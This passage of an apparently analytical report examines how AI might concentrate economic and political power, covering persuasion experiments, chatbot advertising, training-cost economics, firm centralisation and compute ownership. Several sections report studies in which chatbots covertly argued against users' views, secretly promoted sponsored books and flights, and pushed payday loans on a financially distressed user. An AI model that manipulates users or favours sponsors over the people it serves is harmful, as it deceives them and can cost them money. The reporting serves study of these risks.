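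The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from how much information it can provide. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones.

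AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the canvassers' and debaters' effects were no longer detectable. The donation experiment also had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. An organisation that wants lasting influence would probably have to keep talking to people.

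Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways AI persuasion could concentrate influence. Rich organisations could use the best models to replace or outdo human campaigners, and developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities that cannot afford a fundraising firm compete with large ones. Who gains may depend on who can get people to start a conversation, which is easier for an organisation with a famous name or a popular app.

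*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a study in which 3,160 American registered voters used, for their own purposes, a chatbot built by the researchers. They used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

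Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The estimate of the covert effect is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 per cent of the conversations, and 40 per cent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added news stories and suggested topics to encourage economic discussion. The mentions were also weak. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than the rest, perhaps because a passing remark is much less convincing than a full argument.

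A hidden instruction therefore looks like a poor way for a company that controls a popular chatbot to change political opinions. A more forceful instruction might work better but would be easier to notice. Even with the restrained version, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Losing users would be less of a problem for a government that could ban rival chatbots. A company could also train a model to persuade instead of instructing it to, which the experiment did not test.

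### Assistants that recommend and buy

Chatbots have many more chances to persuade people about shopping than about politics, because users ask them what to buy. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored and promoted those books in five ways. The last column gives participants' average accuracy in identifying promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

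| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Higher in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

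Moving sponsored books up the list made little difference, but a chatbot that actively persuaded people nearly tripled those books' share of choices compared with search. Labelling the sponsored books did not significantly reduce the effect. Participants could then swap their book for $1. Only about a third kept the book, but the persuasion groups were no more likely to give it up than the others, which suggests that the chatbot mainly moved people between books they valued about equally. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, though most of those who had chosen to keep it still did. The chatbot might be less persuasive with an expensive purchase.

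Advertising in chatbots is already a business, though a small one beside Google's. OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and it was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that some advertising agencies had complained that they were not seeing results.

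*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system works out what a user wants from several messages and runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI says that it labels ads clearly and that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). If so, the ads are closer to the sponsored places in a list, which had little effect in the book experiment, than to a chatbot that argues for a sponsor. But outsiders cannot easily check this, because they cannot see the instructions a company gives its model.

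Regulators could limit such advertising, and US Senator Edward Markey has proposed banning chatbot advertising to minors. A general limit would have a drawback, however. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), fewer advertisements make a chatbot more pleasant to use but give its owner less reason to pay for better answers.

An assistant's owner could also steer users towards its own products, without payment from any advertiser. This worries the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and published the report *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* in November 2026. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the institute's argument. Since mid-2026 the major AI companies have all released personal agents that can act for ordinary users, and they want one agent to handle shopping, travel, news and messages. If a few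 companies come to dominate, they could charge sellers high commissions, favour those who pay, and use personal data to charge each buyer the most they will accept. They could also influence the political news people see.

The argument depends on people finding it hard to switch agents. Colville accepts that the risks are lower if switching is easy, but notes that Google, Microsoft and Meta can connect their agents to products people already use. Google has 29 such products on the institute's list, including Gmail, Maps and Android. Some information is easy to move between agents. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used a chatbot to have it summarise their preferences for the new one. Moving years of email and saved payment details would be harder. The institute's argument is therefore strongest where one company owns both the agent and the services it uses. It is also a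 forecast about a market that is only months old.

### Can agents help buyers resist?

A personal agent could also make marketing less effective. It can compare a hundred sellers, read the small print and cancel a subscription before it renews, even when the buyer is tired or in a hurry. Where brands profit from what buyers do not know, as they seem to with headache pills, an agent could reduce that profit by telling shoppers what a pharmacist knows. Small sellers might then need less advertising to be found.

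Even an assistant that favours sponsors can be fairly easy to correct. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which an AI travel assistant's instructions mentioned a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. The user could choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at about half the price. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. In two older OpenAI models, it fell from 53 per cent to zero.

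The request is simple, but the user has to think of it, and it worked in a test where the assistant was given both flights. If the assistant's owner keeps a cheaper flight out of the search results, a table cannot include it. An agent that the user pays for, or an open-weight model running on the user's own computer, has less reason to favour a sponsor, though sellers can still try to influence it through the web pages it reads.

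Comparison also does little to help someone who should not buy the product at all. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe serious money problems. The open-weight models promoted the loans in 95.8 per cent of the trials, and the two OpenAI models did so every time.

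## How could advanced AI favour the largest organisations?

A large organisation can spread the cost of an AI model over more customers than a small one, and it can afford more of the computing power that replaces staff. AI may also let a head office run more branches, and a developer with the best AI may use it to build the next model before its rivals. Each of these advantages depends on conditions that may not hold, and some of these changes also help small organisations.

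### Sharing the cost of training

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs of a large AI model into three parts. The largest is the main training run, which the developer pays for once. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as answering medical questions, adds a smaller fixed cost. Running the model costs a little for every request. A developer with more customers therefore has a lower average cost. It also has economies of scope, which are savings from making several products together, because the same model can check computer code and plan a holiday.

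Suppose two firms each spend $2 billion on training equally good models. One has 200 million customers and the other has 20 million.

| Cost per customer | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $10 | $100 | 10 |
| Training plus use, if use costs $10 | $20 | $110 | 5.5 |
| Training plus use, if use costs $100 | $110 | $200 | 1.8 |

The smaller firm always pays $90 more per customer. If use is cheap, it would have to charge several times its rival's price to break even. If use is expensive, both firms have to charge a lot, and the smaller firm might justify its higher price with a slightly better product.

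AI models are expensive to use compared with most software. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Before these accounts became public, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent in the second quarter, which implies that serving customers cost about 56 cents per dollar of revenue. This estimate was probably too pessimistic. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company earned $2.08 per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so these costs were only 48 cents per dollar of revenue, even including training. But an extra customer still almost certainly costs Anthropic much more than it would cost a spreadsheet company.

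In early 2025 Anthropic earned only about 40 cents per dollar of compute. The figure later rose, as one would expect if a growing firm shares its training costs among more customers, although higher prices or more efficient chips would have the same effect. In the third quarter of 2026 it fell to $1.72, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, according to the investment research firm Sacra. A developer that grows faster than its supply of chips can lose some of its economies of scale.

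### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, this means that C(Q₁ + Q₂) is less than C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). In the example above, a single firm serving all 220 million customers would train one model instead of two and save $2 billion.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also found features of monopoly in AI, and concentration at several levels of the industry. But by November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra's revised paper, published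 that month, described the competition as fierce.

Korinek and Vipra thought the market might still become concentrated later, because spending on the compute for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. Suppose customers pay developers $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. That surplus can support ten developers that each spend $2 billion a year on training, but only two that each spend $10 billion. If the surplus also grows fivefold, to $100 billion, it can support ten again. Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear whether training costs or expected profits would rise faster.

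*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by a philosopher and a legal scholar, gives the fullest reply. It argues that training costs are small compared with the size of the market. Some people had guessed that GPT-5 would cost about $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

They also argue that imitating a leading model is cheap. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, so a $2 billion model would cost $250 million two years later. The smaller firm in the example could then train an equally good model for $12.50 per customer. If use costs another $10 per customer, the total would be $22.50, close to the larger firm's original $20. Performance also rises slowly with compute, so a model slightly worse than the best can cost far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek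 reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in 2024, while OpenAI's GPT-4, a worse model, had cost more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure excludes the research that made such a cheap training run possible, but OpenAI's figure also excludes research.

Goldstein and Salib think conversations with users are no longer the best material for improving a model. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This requires good problems more than many users, so network effects may favour the largest developer less. Korinek and Vipra agree that network effects are weaker in AI than in social media, though they expect habit to keep many users with the product they already have.

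Goldstein and Salib's case is convincing for work such as translation, where last year's model is good enough, but weaker where customers will pay a lot for a small advantage. A bank that wants to find the flaws in its software before criminals do may have little use for a model six months behind the one the criminals use. Their argument also covers only the models. They accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and a firm that imitates models cheaply still needs chips.

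Even if competition keeps their profit margins low, AI companies could become enormous. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which the global economy is worth $672 trillion and four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue. Competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of sales, or $100 billion each. These companies would have little power over prices, yet each would take in more money than the US government does today. The dispute over natural monopoly is therefore mainly about prices and profits. Whichever side is right, a few companies could direct far more resources than any company does now.

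### Growing with capital instead of staff

A firm that wants to do more work usually has to hire people, and finding, training and supervising them slows its growth. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, calls AI "synthetic labor" because it does cognitive work but its owner can copy it almost instantly and run it in many places at once. An insurer with enough money could handle twice as many claims by renting more compute, without recruiting anyone. This would continue the trend of the last century, in which the largest firms' share of sales grew much more than their share of workers.

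Anthropic is an extreme example. Lorica reports that its revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million one year to over $6.6 million the next, compared with about $0.3 million at Walmart. However, an AI developer is a poor guide to other industries because it sells the technology that replaces staff. Anthropic also depends less on hiring but more on being able to make large financial commitments. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes a thriving business with $441 billion of commitments, and few organisations could find anyone willing to accept commitments of that size.

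*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Its producers have been able to earn money partly because copyright protects information and partly because it is hard for others to find and interpret. AI makes finding and interpreting it much easier. Once everyone can understand the same published research, the people who profit most are those with the money to act on it.

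For example, suppose a university publishes a recipe for a better battery. Today a small company might profit because its chemists are the first to see why the recipe matters. If AI lets every company see this on the same day, the advantage goes to whoever can build a factory first. Investors would then do best by combining their money and letting a few people or AI agents decide how to use it. The larger pool would earn more, which would attract more money. Vincent and colleagues call the end point a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most financial, informational and market power.

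The argument depends on large pools of capital earning a higher percentage return than small ones. If one investor has $90 billion, another has $10 billion and both reinvest returns of 5 per cent a year, the first will always have 90 per cent of the total. If the first earns 8 per cent instead, its share reaches 97 per cent after 50 years. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that whether bigger pools earn more has been an open question, and that small hedge funds sometimes beat large ones. They predict that with AI, bigger pools will earn more, but they support this with reasoning rather than measurements.

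They also assume that every combination of firms is stronger than its parts. Coase's argument that management costs rise as a firm grows is a reason to doubt this, unless AI removes those costs. Organisations can also raise capital they don't already have. Google had far more money than OpenAI or Anthropic when each began, and it had invented the type of model they used, but investors still funded both. The capital singularity is therefore best read as what would happen if returns rose with size and nothing else intervened. The weaker claim, that AI makes money a better substitute for staff, is much easier to defend.

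### Local knowledge and central control

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never run an economy well because nobody can collect the necessary knowledge in one place. A haulier knows which lorry is driving home half empty, and a mechanic knows which machine fails in damp weather but may not be able to explain how she knows. By the time such facts reach a ministry, many are out of date. Prices let people use this knowledge without reporting it. If a tin mine closes, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they never hear about the mine.

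The same problem limits large firms, which are planned economies on a smaller scale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI reduces this problem in two ways. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, for example by learning from sales records, sensors or transcripts of experts at work. It can also process far more of this data than human managers could.

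Their theory concerns who should own things. Imagine a chain with two cafés. Each manager can make an effort to learn what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort exactly. If she owns the ovens, she can still use what she has learned after a dispute with the chain, so she has more reason to learn it. As long as the knowledge exists only in her head, the ovens are useless to the head office without her, and it is more efficient for her to own them. Once AI has recorded what she knows, the head office can use the ovens without her, and it can also coordinate the two cafés. Central ownership is then certain to be more efficient if

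λ > 1 + 3α.

Here λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable extra effort becomes when the head office directs both cafés together, and α (alpha) is the fraction of her effort's value that a manager could obtain without the head office. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever λ is above 1.6, and may be better at lower values too.

A second version of the model includes the head office's limited attention. If a chain has N cafés and the head office can keep track of only K of them, the condition becomes

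λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must exceed about 6.0 if the head office can track 20 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can track all 100. Better processing could therefore move ownership to the centre even if cafés gain no more from coordination than before. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

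Some firms centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked all its stores to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. But these are selected cases, and better information does not always lead firms to centralise decisions. Bloom and colleagues found that plant managers had more autonomy in firms with planning software.

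One objection is that much local knowledge never becomes data. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work* (2023), Acemoglu quotes Hayek's description of it as knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics". A café manager may see that a regular customer is upset, which no sales record will show. AI also tends to do worse in rare situations, for which it has few examples. The blogger cpwalker adds in *Context Engineering* that someone still has to decide what the AI needs to know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that such limits exist but expect them to matter less as AI improves. Managers could also keep more to themselves, because a manager who expects the head office to copy her knowledge and then replace her has good reason not to write it down.

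Centralising decisions also makes mistakes more likely to happen together. Suppose 1,000 shop managers each have a 1 per cent chance of ordering the wrong stock. On average, ten will get it wrong, and the other 990 shops can help them. If one AI system orders for all 1,000 shops with the same 1 per cent chance of error, the average is still ten, but usually no shop gets the wrong stock and occasionally they all do. *AI monopolies*, Economic Policy's summary of an early draft by Korinek and Vipra, warns of the same weakness in an economy that relies on one or two AI providers. A cautious firm might therefore leave some decisions to local managers, even if the AI is better than the average manager.

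In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that the theory could just as easily imply that AI favours smaller organisations. In a café franchise, the head office often has the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to market a product or manage suppliers, while a manual already covers much of what each café does. If AI makes the head office's skills available to anyone, a café owner can forecast demand and manage her stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb also notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why AI should spread slowly.

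Even if an independent café's AI were as capable as the chain's, the café would have sales data from one shop instead of a thousand and could not buy coffee in the same quantities. A platform could make up for some of these disadvantages, as Shopify does for small online sellers by providing payments and logistics. The owners would keep control of their businesses but might become dependent on the platform. If they did, AI would spread direct control among many owners but concentrate reach in the platform.

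### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can use its best AI to help build the next one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. They note that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code in late 2024. It now writes most of the code at the leading developers. A developer with better AI for internal use than its competitors will make faster progress on the next version, which will help it even more with the version after that.

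The potential acceleration is large because AI research effort can grow much faster than the number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year, and better methods have increased what each unit of compute can achieve. Suppose people do 100 units of research a year, growing by 5 per cent each year, and AI does 1 unit, growing tenfold each year. The total rises from 101 to 115 after one year, 210 after two and about 1,100 after three, when AI does about 90 per cent of the research.

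AI that speeds up AI research concentrates power in one developer only if outsiders have limited access to the best AI, at least for a while. Suppose the leader is six months of ordinary research ahead, and its newest AI doubles the speed of research. If it keeps this AI to itself for a year, it does two years' worth of work while its rivals do one, and its lead grows to 18 months. If it sells access immediately, its rivals speed up too, and its lead stays at six months' worth of work.

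Withholding a model is expensive, however, because the developer loses revenue that would pay for more compute. A company with other large sources of income, such as Google, could afford this more easily than one that depends on selling AI. A developer might also sell a slightly weaker model and keep the strongest for its own researchers, which would preserve much of the revenue and some of its lead.

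Imitation also has to be slow. So far it has been fast. Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones. But imitators may be this fast partly because they can study the leaders' products. Developers try to train their models on the output of leading ones, as Vincent and colleagues mention, and they cannot do this with a model that only its developer can use. Imitators also learn from published research, and the leading developers publish less about their methods than they did before ChatGPT.

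The leader also needs enough compute to test its ideas. If its AI proposes ten times as many experiments but the company has chips for only twice as many, most of the proposals will have to wait. AI might help by choosing better experiments, but a rival with more chips could still overtake the leader. Finally, as Korinek and Vipra point out, the remaining problems must not become harder too quickly. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the last, doubling the speed of research only keeps progress steady.

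These conditions could all hold at once for a few months, but it is much less certain that they could hold for years. A short period might be enough if progress were very fast, which is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the best AI. This is the most speculative way AI could favour the largest organisations, but it could also concentrate control most quickly.

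### States and international NGOs

Governments can spread fixed costs across their whole populations, so larger countries pay less per person. A $100 million AI system for checking tax returns would cost about 30 cents per resident in the United States and about $250 in Iceland. Small countries can avoid much of this cost by buying a system or adapting an open-weight model, but they then depend more on foreign developers.

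AI could also do work that states used to need many officials to do. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers to watch roughly 16 million people. Software can now read messages and transcribe calls at falling cost, so surveillance on this scale no longer needs as many willing participants. The same technology can process benefit claims faster or find tax fraud. Rulers who need less help from people to govern may also have less reason to listen to them. Citizens can also use AI against the state, for example to appeal against every decision or find gaps in the tax code. This could create more work for officials than AI saves.

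Hayek's argument was originally about states. Acemoglu thinks that AI could in theory make central planning work, but he warns that even well-meant centralisation has economic and political drawbacks. A government that knew everything its citizens bought would still have to decide whose wishes came first. In AI research, a state's main advantage is its legal power, because it does not need to build the best model if it can regulate the company that does, take it over or cut off its supply of chips.

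International NGOs can do little of this. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about a third of the annual income of the 50 largest American NGOs combined. A charity cannot sell shares to raise capital, and the terms of many of its grants forbid spending the money on computers. NGOs will therefore mostly use AI that others have built, and may fall further behind firms and states.

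However, AI might help small NGOs compete with large ones, which win government grants partly because they have the staff to handle the paperwork. If AI can write the applications and financial reports, a clinic in Kenya could apply for money directly instead of working for an international charity. Donors would have to trust these documents, and checking many small grants would also have to become cheaper for them.

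### Forces that spread capability

The price of AI has fallen quickly. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model and, in August 2025, $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5, according to Goldstein and Salib. A small firm can therefore buy abilities that no company had a few years ago. Its total bill may still rise, since an agent that works for hours uses many more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question.

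Open-weight models limit what the owners of closed models can charge. If a developer doubles its price or cuts off a customer, the customer can switch to an open model and accept slightly worse results. Vincent and colleagues doubt that this is enough to prevent concentration, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because profiting from an open model can require capital. A hospital that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, but it can rent them from any of several companies, none of which can withdraw the model.

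AI also makes it cheaper to start a business. Goldfarb cites a 2025 field experiment in which individuals with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it. A founder who would once have needed a designer, a bookkeeper and a programmer might now start alone.

Large organisations, including AI developers, gain economies of scale by spreading fixed costs over more customers. AI can weaken this advantage in other industries by lowering those costs. Suppose a travel agency of any size needs office staff costing $1 million a year. An agency with 1,000 customers pays $1,000 per customer, and one with 100,000 customers pays $10. If AI does the same work for $50,000, the costs fall to $50 and $0.50 per customer. The large agency's cost advantage shrinks from $990 per customer to less than $50, which the small agency can make up for with better service.

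AI could therefore make the travel industry less concentrated while the market for the AI it uses becomes more concentrated. The small agency's gain depends on how many AI suppliers it can choose from. If there is only one, that supplier can raise its price until most of the agency's saving is gone, or open its own travel agency.

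## Is AI already concentrating control of resources?

So far, AI has concentrated control of the most advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Developers compete much more closely over models, and it is unclear whether AI has made large firms in other industries larger.

### From minerals to models

A chatbot depends on a long chain of suppliers. Its developer needs computing power, often from a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet. The cloud company needs chips, and chipmakers need specialised machines and refined metals. Akimitsu calculated a Herfindahl index for most links in this chain, using data available in July 2026. Where a source named only the largest holders, Akimitsu added up the squares of their shares and left out the rest, so the result is a minimum. For example, the three largest cloud companies had 29, 20 and 13 per cent of the market in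 late 2025, which gives 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410.

| Step | Leading share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest developer) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud services | 63% (three largest firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
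| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

High-bandwidth memory is fast memory that sits beside the processor, and packaging joins the two. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of this packaging. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips.

The last two rows of the table count countries while the others count firms, so the table can't establish that concentration rises towards the raw materials. Gallium would score 9,804 even if dozens of Chinese refiners competed with one another. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in a 2025 sample and American ones released 68, which gives an index of about 4,000 by country but only about 490 by developer. Among the rows that count firms, chipmaking is still far more concentrated than models or cloud services. Most of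 the figures describe 2025, but some of the chip shares come from a 2021 study.

A concentrated supplier can hurt its customers by raising the price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that the harm from a higher price depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If gallium makes up 0.01 per cent of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.09 per cent to that cost. But a manufacturer that cannot get gallium cannot make the chip. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

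China's position in minerals comes mostly from its refineries. It has 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt. Other countries could build refineries too, and Western plants that process aluminium ore could recover gallium from it without a new mine. But a dominant producer can cut its prices until new competitors fail. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

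Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends on which chips one counts. Akimitsu puts it at about 86 per cent. But Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres. With these included, Nvidia has a little over 60 per cent of total AI computing power, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of data from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia also depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue, and some of those customers design rival chips.

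### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most because of its own chips. The five companies' growing share of a rapidly growing total is the clearest evidence that control of a resource has become more concentrated during the AI boom.

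The estimate is approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second. Epoch AI leaves out chips smuggled into China and cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the total. Outside investors may partly own some of the compute assigned to a technology company.

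The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train the best-known models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
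| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

If these five developers were the whole market, the Herfindahl index would be about 2,200, the same as for 4.5 developers of equal size. None of the five is far ahead, and the intervals overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been first.

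A developer that rents its compute depends on the owner's decisions about prices and which customers get priority. But OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and, more recently, SpaceX, so each has some power to bargain by threatening to switch suppliers. That power is weaker when chips are scarce and every supplier is full.

Cloud services as a whole have become slightly less concentrated. The share of the three largest companies rose from 61 to 63 per cent in the two years to the third quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*. A year later it was back to 61 per cent, with Amazon at 26, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Akimitsu's method gives an index of 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293, down from 1,410. Meanwhile the market grew by 55 per cent to $168 billion a quarter, and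 SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. The analyst who compiles the figures expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. The figures also include ordinary website hosting and data storage, so the market for AI compute alone could be more concentrated.

States invest in the AI industry as well as regulate it. State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to Global SWF. That is less than a sixth of what five large technology companies spent on capital investment that year, and "digitalisation" covers much besides AI. State money may matter more to start-ups, which cannot pay for data centres out of profits from an older business. Fortune (2026) reports that investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to raise money easily from stock markets or Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds. A fund with a small stake seldom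 decides what a company does, but a company that needs more funding has good reason to listen to it.

### The United States and China

Chinese developers release many of the leading models, but China has far less computing power than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much heat it could remove, and from this estimated that the four buildings suited to AI could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

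The Horinger site in China had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. One of Horinger's four buildings was not yet running, but if it added a third more capacity, Colossus 2 would still have roughly ten times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

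Two data centres cannot represent two countries, but broader figures also show China behind the US. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of compute will be roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because US export controls deny its manufacturer the best lithography machines. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), China also has only three of the 60 largest AI data centres that Epoch AI had listed by July 2026. However, that list covers only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so it could miss Chinese sites.

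Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign compute they can reach remotely at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 12 times the capacity of Horinger. It gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that forecast came out in October, before the United States tightened its rules on remote access. Rented chips narrow the gap in compute but give China less control than chips on its own soil, because a foreign government can order the owner to cut off the service.

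### How long does a lead in models last?

Leads in AI models have usually lasted months. Goldstein and Salib estimated a gap of six months for open-weight models. More recently, the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put the American lead over Chinese models at nine months, up from three to six. Such estimates depend on the method used, which is usually to find when a new model matches an older one's test score. Developers can train their models for well-known tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it is in ordinary work. They may also keep their best models for internal use, so the true gap could be larger than comparisons of released models show.

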